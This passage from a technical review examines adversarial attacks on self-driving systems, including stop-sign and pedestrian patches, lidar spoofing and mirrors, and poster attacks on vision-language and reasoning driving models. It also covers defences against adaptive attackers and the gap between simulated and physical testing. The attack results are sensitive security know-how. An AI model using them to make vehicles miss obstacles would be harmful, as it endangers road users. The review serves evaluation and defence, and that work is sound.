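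This margin can't be converted into a distance in metres or a tolerance for bad weather. Fog or a low sun can change pixels by far more than 8 levels, but neither is chosen to cause a crash. A poster can also change pixels by any amount, but only in the part of the view it covers.

The pixel bound also describes realistic digital attackers poorly. Someone who controls the camera feed could replace the whole image, and has a reason to keep the change small only if a person or a detector is checking the feed. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the pixel-bounded setting a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who make security claims to describe at least one realistic situation where their rules for the attacker would apply. The advertising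 panels in the vision-language studies meet that standard better than pixel bounds do.

Some newer attacks search for natural-looking changes to the scene. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) generated images with such changes to mislead a mapping model, then tested them on the driving model VAD. In one test, the images shifted VAD's plans further than pixel-bounded changes or patches did. In another, which aimed to create false road boundaries, all three methods shifted the plans by about 0.45 m. A shift of that size could be harmless on a wide road but serious beside a kerb.

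### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence can look effective because the attack was designed without it in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends testing every defence with an adaptive attack, which researchers design after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. It also recommends scoring the defence against the best attack for each image. If two attacks cause errors on different halves of the images, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

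Testing a defence against adaptive attacks may not be enough to show that it is secure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried such attacks. No single strategy worked against all of them, so passing a standard set of attacks is weak evidence of security.

Driving research often doesn't test defenses against attacks adapted to them. Bouzidi and colleagues tried three simple image filters against their attack but didn't adapt the attack to the filters. Smoothing the image reduced DiffusionDrive's loss from 58% to 33%, but no filter helped the GTRS planners much. An adapted attack would presumably do at least as well.

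Sahu and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered images by comparing views from overlapping cameras and successive frames. They trained it on the same three attacks it was meant to catch. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade such detectors, are possible, but suggest that these may need too much computing for a real-time system. That is a poor reason to leave adaptive attacks out of the tests, since an attacker can prepare a patch or a fixed pixel change in advance.

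Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran adaptive attacks on defences for software that detects people. Against ordinary patches, the best defence raised average precision from 31 to 77 out of 100. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences, although defences with complex or random components held up better. Another leading defence took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 450 m.

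They also photographed printed patches from 3 m, 6 m and 9 m away, and the patches became less effective with distance. The car in the braking example needs 26 m to stop, so these photographs don't show whether a printed patch would work from far enough away to cause a crash.

Making a model more resistant to one attack may leave it more exposed to another. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on two versions of Alpamayo, a model that reasons in words before it drives. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time against the first version and 48% against the second, which had extra reinforcement learning. But attacks that slow the model's reasoning succeeded more often against the second version.

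Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a geometric check, without a neural network, that would reject the planner's chosen path if it were unsafe. This would address the weakness they describe, but they did not test it. An adaptive attacker would try to fool the check as well. If the check took its obstacle positions from the same camera, hiding the obstacle might defeat both the planner and the check, so the check would probably need lidar or another independent sensor.

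## Adversarial tests on complete driving systems and commercial cars

An attack can fool a car's camera software without affecting how the car drives. Other software filters the detections, the car may have a second sensor, and a driver may step in. Only a test of the complete system shows whether an error gets past all of these.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

When a car with modular software approaches a stop sign, a detector searches each camera image for the sign, and a tracker links the detections over time. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Once the tracker accepts the sign, the planner sets a stopping point and the controller brakes.

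Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), takes 20 images a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 15 m to stop. It moves 0.67 m between images, so the tracker keeps an accepted sign for 4 m after the last detection. To make the car overrun the line, an attacker must ensure the tracker has no sign when the car is 15 m away. Misses at 40 m don't help if the detector finds the sign at 25 m, and misses at 5 m come too late to prevent most of the braking.

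*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, sets out similar conditions for other attacks. A laser that hides an object from a lidar leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data, and the misses are continuous and happen close to the object.

### The 2023 stop-sign study

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed stop-sign attacks through this whole chain. Earlier researchers had counted only the images in which a detector missed the sign.

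The team printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 m down to 4 m away. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured how often each one found the sign at each distance. They then simulated the approach in LGSVL, dropping detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from openpilot.

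The vehicle made ten runs with each attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph and never crossed the stop line, even though the most effective attack, on the detector YOLOv2, had a component success rate of 71.2%. The table shows how often two of the detectors found the sign.

| Distance | YOLOv2, clean sign | YOLOv2, attacked sign | YOLOv5, clean sign | YOLOv5, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
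| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% figure is the average miss rate over the nine distances, and at five of them YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign either. The clean sign's average miss rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the pattern adds less than five percentage points. Between 10 m and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

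The attack on YOLOv5 had a much lower success rate, 41.0%, but made a bigger difference, since a clean sign would score 26.0% on the same measure. It worked mainly at long range. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to stop, and YOLOv5 still detected the attacked sign in 88.2% of images from just before the car came within 20 m of it.

### What no violations in 30 runs can show

By the 3/N rule, 30 runs without a violation put the upper limit on an attack's success rate at about 10%. For ten runs at a single speed, the limit is 26%.

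The ten runs at 25 mph may be the only fair test of the YOLOv2 attack. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues included only speeds at which the car obeyed a clean sign, and they left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. This suggests that the car disobeyed clean signs at those speeds, but their first set of results lists no such violations.

The simulation also treats misses in successive images as independent. Under one attack, another detector, YOLOv3, still detected the sign in 90.4% of images taken between 20 m and 15 m away. A car travelling at 30 mph takes about seven images over that distance. If misses are independent, the chance of at least six in a row among those seven images is about 1 in 670,000. But the detection rate would also be 90.4% if glare hid the sign for the whole stretch on 9.6% of approaches and the detector never missed it otherwise. The chance of at least six misses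 in a row would then be nearly 1 in 10.

Assuming that detections in different images are independent can also make an attack look more effective than it is, because the tracker accepts a sign only after four detections in a row. If a detector finds the sign in a random half of the images, a sequence of seven images contains four detections in a row only 16% of the time. If it instead finds the sign in every image on half of the approaches and in no images on the other half, the tracker accepts the sign 50% of the time.

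In practice, misses often come in groups. The vision-language models attacked with posters gave wrong answers for more than six frames in a row on average, and flashing lights can produce a regular pattern of misses. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights, then ran four open-source detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 out of 1 while the lights were off. When the lights flashed, the scores rose and fell with them, dropping below 0.4 for at least three detectors. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem.

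Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detection software, so the experiment does not show how the car would have reacted. However, the US road-safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to emergency lights.

### An attack designed around the whole system

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to work where the car makes its decision. Attack designers usually give every image size equal weight when they optimise a pattern. A real approach does not produce equal numbers of each size, because a sign's size in the image depends on distance:

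size in image = focal length × real size / distance

At constant speed, a sign's size in the image doubles as the car drives from 40 m to 20 m away, then doubles again by 10 m in half the time. The number of images at each size is proportional to 1/size², so the redesigned attack gives more weight to small, distant signs. It also excludes distances at which the car is too close to stop or too far away for the detector to find an unaltered sign.

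| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a component success rate of 62.3%, while the original attack on YOLOv2 had a higher rate, 71.2%, but caused no violations. Reaching 10% at 25 mph required a further adjustment to the pattern. Without that adjustment, the detector still found the sign in about 96% of images between 15 m and 10 m, just before the car had to brake.

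These results have the same weaknesses as the earlier results of zero, because they come from ten runs per speed and the misses are random. The attacker also needs to know the detector's internal parameters.

How hard the car can brake also matters. When the researchers limited deceleration to 3.4 m/s², the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, because at that deceleration the car needs 36 m to stop, and YOLOv5 detects even a clean sign in only about a quarter of images at that distance. The comparison has no runs with a clean sign.

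Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. An existing T-shirt pattern, not designed around the whole system, led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. The redesigned version raised this to 82%. At distances of 15 to 20 m, the existing pattern hid the pedestrian from YOLOv2 in 86% of images, compared with 65% for the stop-sign pattern. These results also lack a control with an ordinary T-shirt.

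### Emergency braking and the driver

Even if the main software misses an obstacle, automatic emergency braking may prevent the crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this with openpilot in a simulator. They added errors to the software's outputs, with sizes taken from earlier patch studies, rather than using actual patches. Their experiments therefore show what happens after a patch has worked, but not how often a patch would work.

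Their emergency system first brakes when the time to collision falls below a limit that depends on the car's speed:

distance ahead / closing speed < car's speed / 3.8

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a vehicle at 14 m/s, so the gap closes at 6 m/s. The emergency system brakes when the time to collision falls to 5.3 s, which happens at a gap of about 32 m. One of the errors that Chen and colleagues used makes the vehicle ahead appear 38 m further away. If the emergency system uses this false distance, the calculated time to collision is still 38/6 = 6.3 s at the moment of impact, so the system never brakes. If it has its own radar, it still brakes at 32 m.

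The simulations also showed that an independent sensor was critical. Some cars don't have one, and some switch off emergency braking while driver assistance is active.

Steering attacks were harder to stop. The simulated driver normally took 2.5 s to react once the car was within 0.5 m of a lane line. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s would be 0.75 m over the line by the time the driver reacted. Highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more of these accidents.

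An extra sensor isn't a complete defence, however. Roughly half of the 21 studies reviewed by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked at systems that combined several types of sensor, and the rest looked at systems with only one. Nearly all the attacks on combined sensors required knowledge of the model's internals, which would make them harder to carry out.

### Tests on small self-driving vehicles

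Small vehicles let researchers run attacks on real hardware without endangering anyone. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran ten trials of each attack on camera-guided robots travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. The table shows how far the steering moved from its usual value, on the software's own scale.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
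|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | None |
| Single-step pixel change | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Repeated pixel optimisation | 0.419 | 68.5% |

The projector attack worked as well as the single-step pixel attack and needed no access to the software. The strongest pixel attack ran on the robot's own processor, so it also slowed the robot's reactions. If the robot normally processes 30 images a second, a 68.5% drop in that rate means it moves 21 cm between images at 2 m/s instead of 7 cm. Some of the steering error may come from this delay, which would not occur if the attacker had prepared the pixel change in advance.

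Nguyen and colleagues describe steering deviation as a proxy. They did not measure lane departures or collisions, so the numbers don't show whether the robots would have crashed.

*Beyond Crash* reports a more complete attack on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car. Patches shown on a phone screen changed its steering, and the car completed the attacker's planned manoeuvres in both indoor settings tested. The patches therefore worked despite camera noise and changes in lighting. A full-size car at road speed would have less time to view a patch and might have other sensors.

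### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Earlier researchers tested lidar attacks on stationary or very slow vehicles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside laser that finds a moving car's lidar with an infrared camera and follows it from up to 110 m away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). At 60 km/h, their attack to hide objects from the lidar succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away.

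With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs about 31 m to stop. An object that stays hidden until the car is 20 m away can therefore cause a crash, unless another sensor detects it sooner.

Some newer lidars check whether returning pulses match the ones they sent. Sato and colleagues developed a second attack against these sensors, which succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. If the hidden object is next to the laser and the car detects it at 40 m, the car can stop with about 9 m to spare, so even an attack that always works up to that point could fail to cause a crash.

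The team also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, which failed to detect a mock car and hit it. They ran the test at 5 km/h to avoid damage. The result shows that the attack can work against a complete driving system, but not that it would work at 60 km/h.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) achieved similar effects with ordinary mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors redirected the lidar's beams, making false objects appear in its data or real ones disappear. The study modeled these effects from physical experiments, and its tests with Autoware and CARLA showed that the errors could trigger dangerous driving.

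A lidar attack can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its position. None of the 21 studies in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues attacked localisation, the software that makes this estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) did so on real ground vehicles and caused errors of more than 4.2 m in three common localisation methods. These errors exceed the width of a typical lane, but whether a car would leave its lane depends on how it combines lidar with cameras and other sensors.

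### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Commercial cars may have safeguards that research software lacks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and car function. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

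Two out of 30 is 6.67%, so both successful combinations must have worked in every run. The average is therefore misleading for any particular car. If a car's stop-sign recognition fails every time, the other 28 results don't make its owner any safer.

Each combination had only three runs. A combination with no successes could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one with three successes could have a rate as low as 37%. The overall finding is more secure, because 84 runs without effect put the average success rate of the 28 combinations below about 4%.

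The gap is probably partly because the original researchers designed their patterns for models they could study, while carmakers keep their software secret. An attacker who bought one of the cars and tuned a pattern to it might succeed more often.

The researchers judged each run by the sign shown on the dashboard display, not by whether the car braked. The tests therefore cover the car's complete sign-recognition function but not how it drives. A driver could still notice the real stop sign and brake.

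### How sign memory changes the odds

The study suggests sign memory as a major reason for the low success rate. A car with this feature keeps a sign once it has recognised it, even if the camera then loses sight of it. To hide a real sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to recognise it. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are n independent attempts:

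chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per image (p) | Hiding, 10 images | Faking, 10 images | Hiding, 30 images | Faking, 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 9.6% | almost 0% | 26% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% | almost 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% | 4.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% | 74% | almost 100% |

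These numbers again assume that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each image. If it works on either every image of an approach or none, the chance of hiding a sign and the chance of faking one both equal p, so grouped errors make signs easier to hide and harder to fake than in the table. A fake sign would also be less likely to fool a car that requires several detections in a row before it accepts a sign.

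Sign memory can't explain all the results. One car, which the study calls C1, had no sign memory but resisted every attack. Another, C2, had sign memory, yet a successful attack still made its stop-sign function fail every time. The cars' detectors presumably differed in how vulnerable they were to the patterns.

All runs took place at 5 mph, which may also have affected the results because a car gets many more images of each sign at that speed than in normal traffic. Suppose a car remembers a sign once it has recognised it, takes 20 images a second and can recognise a sign over the last 30 m. It gets about 268 images at 5 mph and 54 at 25 mph. If the results for each image are independent, a pattern that hides the sign in 99% of images would succeed on 7% of approaches at 5 mph and 58% at 25 mph. Slow tests could therefore underestimate how well hiding attacks work at normal speed and overestimate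 how well faking attacks do.

Component tests can therefore overstate the danger of attacks that must succeed on nearly every image and understate the danger of attacks that need to succeed only once, or only in the few metres before the car must brake.

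## The same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles

Most of the driving failures described so far happened in simulators. To find out whether a simulated result holds for a physical vehicle, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on the vehicle, then compare the outcomes.

In their mapping of reality-gap research, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where the reverse happens. Either error could occur in the braking example, where the car has to stop for a vehicle 40 m ahead. If the simulator shows a wet road but lets the car brake as hard as on a dry one, the simulated car stops with 13.75 m to spare while the real one crashes, which is false confidence. If the road is dry but the artificial images delay detection by a second, the simulated car crashes while the real one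 stops in time, which is a false alarm.

### The table of verdicts

The table below gives invented results for 1,000 scenarios that a team ran both ways.

| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 930 | 20 (false confidence) |
| Simulated failure | 30 (false alarms) | 20 |

The simulated and physical verdicts agree in 95% of scenarios, but the simulation missed half of the 40 physical failures, and 60% of the failures it reported were false alarms. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree with the physical result in 96% of them. When failures are rare, a high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can predict them, and Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to publish all four numbers.

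If a team requires a larger simulated margin for a pass, such as 3 m, fewer dangerous cases will get through, but engineers will spend more time on failures that would never happen on the road.

### A small car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its 11 m indoor track. Three lane-keeping networks each drove one simulated and one physical lap for every combination of 19 image effects, such as blur or fog, and five strengths, giving 285 pairs of laps. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

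Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical track. The paper doesn't report how many simulated failures passed physically, but its other counts imply about 18 of nearly 200, or 9%. This estimate is approximate because the paper's tables disagree slightly on the number of simulated passes. For damaged images, the simulator was more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each lap went. The score was the same in 165 pairs, worse on the physical track in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

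Adversarial images gave the opposite result. Stocco and colleagues added a fixed pattern to every camera image to force the car off course. Ten of the 32 simulated failures did not recur on the physical track, and none of the four simulated passes became a physical failure. They conclude that simulation alone is enough to test such attacks. Four passes, all by the same network, are far too few to support this conclusion, because they are compatible with a false-confidence rate as high as 53%.

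In the study, the researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so some of the disagreements between simulation and reality may come from differences between the two trained networks. The cars' positions in the lane differed significantly between the two settings even though the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, so comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed the gap.

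Stocco and colleagues tried to predict which simulated passes needed a physical test. Repeating only the 42 laps in which the network's uncertainty was above a threshold would have exposed 21 of the 25 physical failures and saved about 13 hours. They report that this would have missed 5% of failures, but that figure is the four missed failures divided by all 86 laps. The four missed failures are 16% of the physical failures.

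### A full-size car and a pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran matched tests in simulation and with a full-size Lincoln MKZ controlled by Apollo. In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers copied a Californian test track in the LGSVL simulator and ran 1,294 versions of the scenario there, varying the pedestrian's timing. About 2% were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

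They then ran seven versions on the real track with a moving dummy as the pedestrian. The margin in the table is the smallest distance between the two centres minus 2.5 m, so a negative margin is a failure.

| Version | Simulated margin | Margins on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | −0.27 m | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 m |
| Unsafe 2 | −0.59 m | −0.92, −0.26, −0.06, 0.74 m |
| Marginal 1 | 1.55 m | 4.70, 5.39 m |
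| Marginal 2 | 2.28 m | 0.90, 5.51, 5.55, 5.98, 11.88 m |
| Marginal 3 | 3.35 m | −0.56, 3.23, 3.86 m |
| Safe 1 | 2.95 m | 0.29, 5.35, 6.00 m |
| Safe 2 | 3.45 m | 3.86, 6.50 m |

Of the eight track runs of versions that had been unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of versions that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%).

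The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because so few simulated cases were unsafe. If the same rates held for all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes. Most of the versions that were unsafe on the track would therefore have passed in simulation. This probably overstates the problem, because ten of the 15 runs used "marginal" versions, chosen because their timings were close to those of simulated failures, and the one unsafe run was among them. The five runs of "safe" versions all passed, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

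Simulation and track tests also agree more closely on verdicts than on margins. In one run of Safe 1, the margin fell from 2.95 m in simulation to 29 cm on the track, a near miss that still counts as agreement because both verdicts were safe. In 17 of 23 runs, the car kept further from the pedestrian on the track than in simulation. But in one version with among the largest simulated margins, the track margin was 3.9 m smaller than the simulated one, the largest shortfall of any run.

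Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning errors, in which the car typically alternated between yielding and going first. In the run with the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Some of the differences between the simulated and track results come from the track experiment rather than the simulator, since a person had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. The study has few runs partly because each day of testing needed about eight people and setup took half the day.

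### Which part of the simulation causes the error

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems in four settings, ranging from full simulation to full physical testing. They used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor. One driving system was an end-to-end network trained on real images, and the other was a modular system that detects obstacles with the depth sensor. In one of the two intermediate settings, the real car moves but its software receives only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

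The table gives the number of failed runs for the three combinations in which anything failed.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles close to a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles close to a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

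The first row shows a false alarm, and the other two show false confidence. Over all courses, 5 of 29 simulated runs and 7 of 29 physical runs failed. The totals are fairly close, but every simulated failure was in a combination where the physical car always passed, so similar overall failure rates can be a coincidence.

Simulated sensing seems to be the main cause. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and physically. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight, but these errors didn't change whether the system passed on this course.

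Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as physical testing in every combination, though the cars did not always leave the lane in quite the same place. It still requires a physical car and space to drive it, but virtual obstacles can't be damaged. The tests used a toy-sized car moving slowly indoors, and errors in simulated motion could matter much more for a full-size car at road speed.

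### From CARLA to a full-size van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved a driving model from CARLA to a full-size electric van without training it on any real driving. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a vision-language model helping to score its behaviour. In CARLA, the model receives a clean overhead map of the road and nearby objects, which no real camera can supply. On the van, their software makes a similar map by labelling the pixels of the front camera image and projecting them onto the ground. Another module converts the model's outputs into commands for the van. After about 30 minutes of calibration, they tested the van on car-following, obstacle avoidance and stop signs in Madison, Wisconsin.

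The projection is sensitive to small errors in the camera's angle. If the camera is 2 m above a flat road and points half a degree further down than the software assumes, the software will place an object 40 m away at 48.5 m. A vehicle that timed its braking by that distance would lose more than half of the 13.75 m margin in the braking example.

Huang and colleagues call the drive a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that a model trained only in simulation can control a full-size vehicle. But a successful demonstration can't establish how often a model that passes or fails a test in CARLA would do the same in a physical vehicle. Researchers would have to run matched scenarios many times with the van, including some in which the model fails in CARLA.

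### Disagreement within and between simulators

Repeating a test in the same simulator can also give different results. Fremont and colleagues measured the pedestrian's actual timing in four track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. They compared the resulting paths using a measure of the worst deviation, in which one metre counts the same as one second. Simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, and from the track run by 5.1 to 10.9. The simulator, LGSVL, always gives the same output for the same input, so the variation between repeats must have come from Apollo or its connection to LGSVL.

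This variation makes single comparisons hard to interpret. If a car fails a test 30% of the time and a perfect simulator reproduces that rate, one simulated run and one physical run will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Chance could therefore explain some of the mismatches in the 2021 study, which had only one lap for each setting. Repeated runs help separate chance from a real gap. In the 2025 study, the modular system failed in four of eight physical runs and in none of eight simulated ones. If the true failure rates were equal, all four failures would fall on the physical side only about 4% of the time.

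Results can differ even more between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes the same lane-keeping system driving a 70 m road with three bends in three simulators. The system stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. The three results don't show which simulator a physical car would match.

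MultiSim treats agreement between simulators as evidence that the driving system caused a failure. It generates roads, runs each one in more than one simulator, and favours roads on which the car fails in all of them. It then varies those roads and repeats the search. On average, 70% of the failures it found recurred across simulators, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for an earlier method that searches each simulator separately and then merges the results.

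Agreement between simulators is most informative when they make different mistakes. Two simulators that each give a false alarm in 10% of harmless tests will both do so in only 1% if their errors are independent, but in 10% if the errors have the same source. In the 2025 small-car study, the end-to-end network never failed in fully physical tests, but it failed all five runs in full simulation and all five with a real car and simulated sensors. The two settings with simulated sensors made the same error because they used the same artificial images.

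Requiring the simulators to agree also discards real failures. If each simulator independently reproduces 80% of them, only 64% will appear in both, so the share missed rises from 20% to 36%. The requirement is reasonable for finding failures worth an engineer's attention, which is what Sorokin and colleagues wanted, but it would be a bad rule for deciding that a car is safe.

### Reconstructed scenes and generated worlds

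Newer simulators largely solve the problem of artificial-looking images. Some, such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM, reconstruct recorded scenes, which developers can compare with the source recording, at least near the recorded path. Others use a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. A world model can produce events that nobody recorded, so developers have no recording to compare them with.

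*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a planner made nearly the same plans from its world model's images as from the original camera frames. The planned positions after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. A drive could still turn out differently, because the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 s. If disagreements are independent from one plan to the next, the chance of at least one different go-or-stop decision over eight seconds, or 15 plans, is 14%.

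More importantly, the comparison uses frames from places where the recorded car went. In a closed-loop run, the planner may brake earlier than the human did, and the simulator then has to generate images of a situation that never happened. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, as in the AlpaSim tests by Gao and colleagues, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. A recorded car behind could therefore hit the braking car when a real driver would have slowed down, and that crash would be a false alarm however realistic the images were.

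A simulator can also produce realistic images while getting the physics wrong. In the braking example, the road looked wet but the simulated tyres did not lose grip, which led to false confidence.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of the images. The driving model, traffic, physics and starting positions stay the same, and only the image source changes, from a reconstruction-based one to a generative one. This can show how much the choice of images changes the driving, but not which source is closer to the real road.

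### What a generated world must demonstrate

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a world model needs testing before anyone uses it to test a car. Most world models learn from recordings of ordinary human driving, which contain few examples of a car steering towards a wall or braking far too late. A faulty driving model may do either, and its safety assessment then depends on the world model's least reliable predictions.

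They propose five levels, each of which requires all those below it.

| Level | What a developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing about safety | The video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | The world responds to the car's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different video |
| L2 | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time | Reactions match real behaviour, and the simulator refuses unfamiliar inputs |
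| L3 | Failures can be traced to the simulator or the driving model | A method for separating the two, checked against real failures |
| L4 | Verdicts count as safety evidence within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues gave two world models, Vista and Epona, 400 driving clips with commands to, for example, turn or slow down. Another network then estimated what the car did in each generated video.

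| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista makes more realistic video, but Epona follows commands better, so choosing a simulator by image quality would pick the wrong one for testing a driving model. Both models reach L1 because they produce the right manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. For L2, the researchers measured only the time limit and did not compare the generated reactions with real vehicle physics.

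Even these limits rule out many safety tests. The car in the braking example takes 3 s to react and stop, which is nearly twice Vista's limit and only just within Epona's. Both models also handled starting and stopping poorly, and braking tests depend on them.

Oefinger and colleagues present the levels as a first proposal and have not established that they are sufficient or in the right order. L4 in particular needs more than a correlation between simulated and physical margins. If every simulated margin were exactly 3 m larger than the physical one, the correlation would be perfect, but every car with a simulated margin of 2 m would crash on the road. Developers would also have to repeat the tests with real vehicles and report how many simulated passes became failures.

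## The record of robotaxis and driver-assistance systems on public roads

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says it checks each new release against its own acceptance criteria and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to drive without a person. Its road record is therefore evidence about that process, and includes a low crash rate and several failures that the process did not prevent. Failures on the road do not directly test nuScenes or CARLA, because neither Waymo nor Tesla approved its system on the basis of scores from either.

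### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The newest comparison is Waymo's own. The company counts crashes in the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and uses police records to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
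|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
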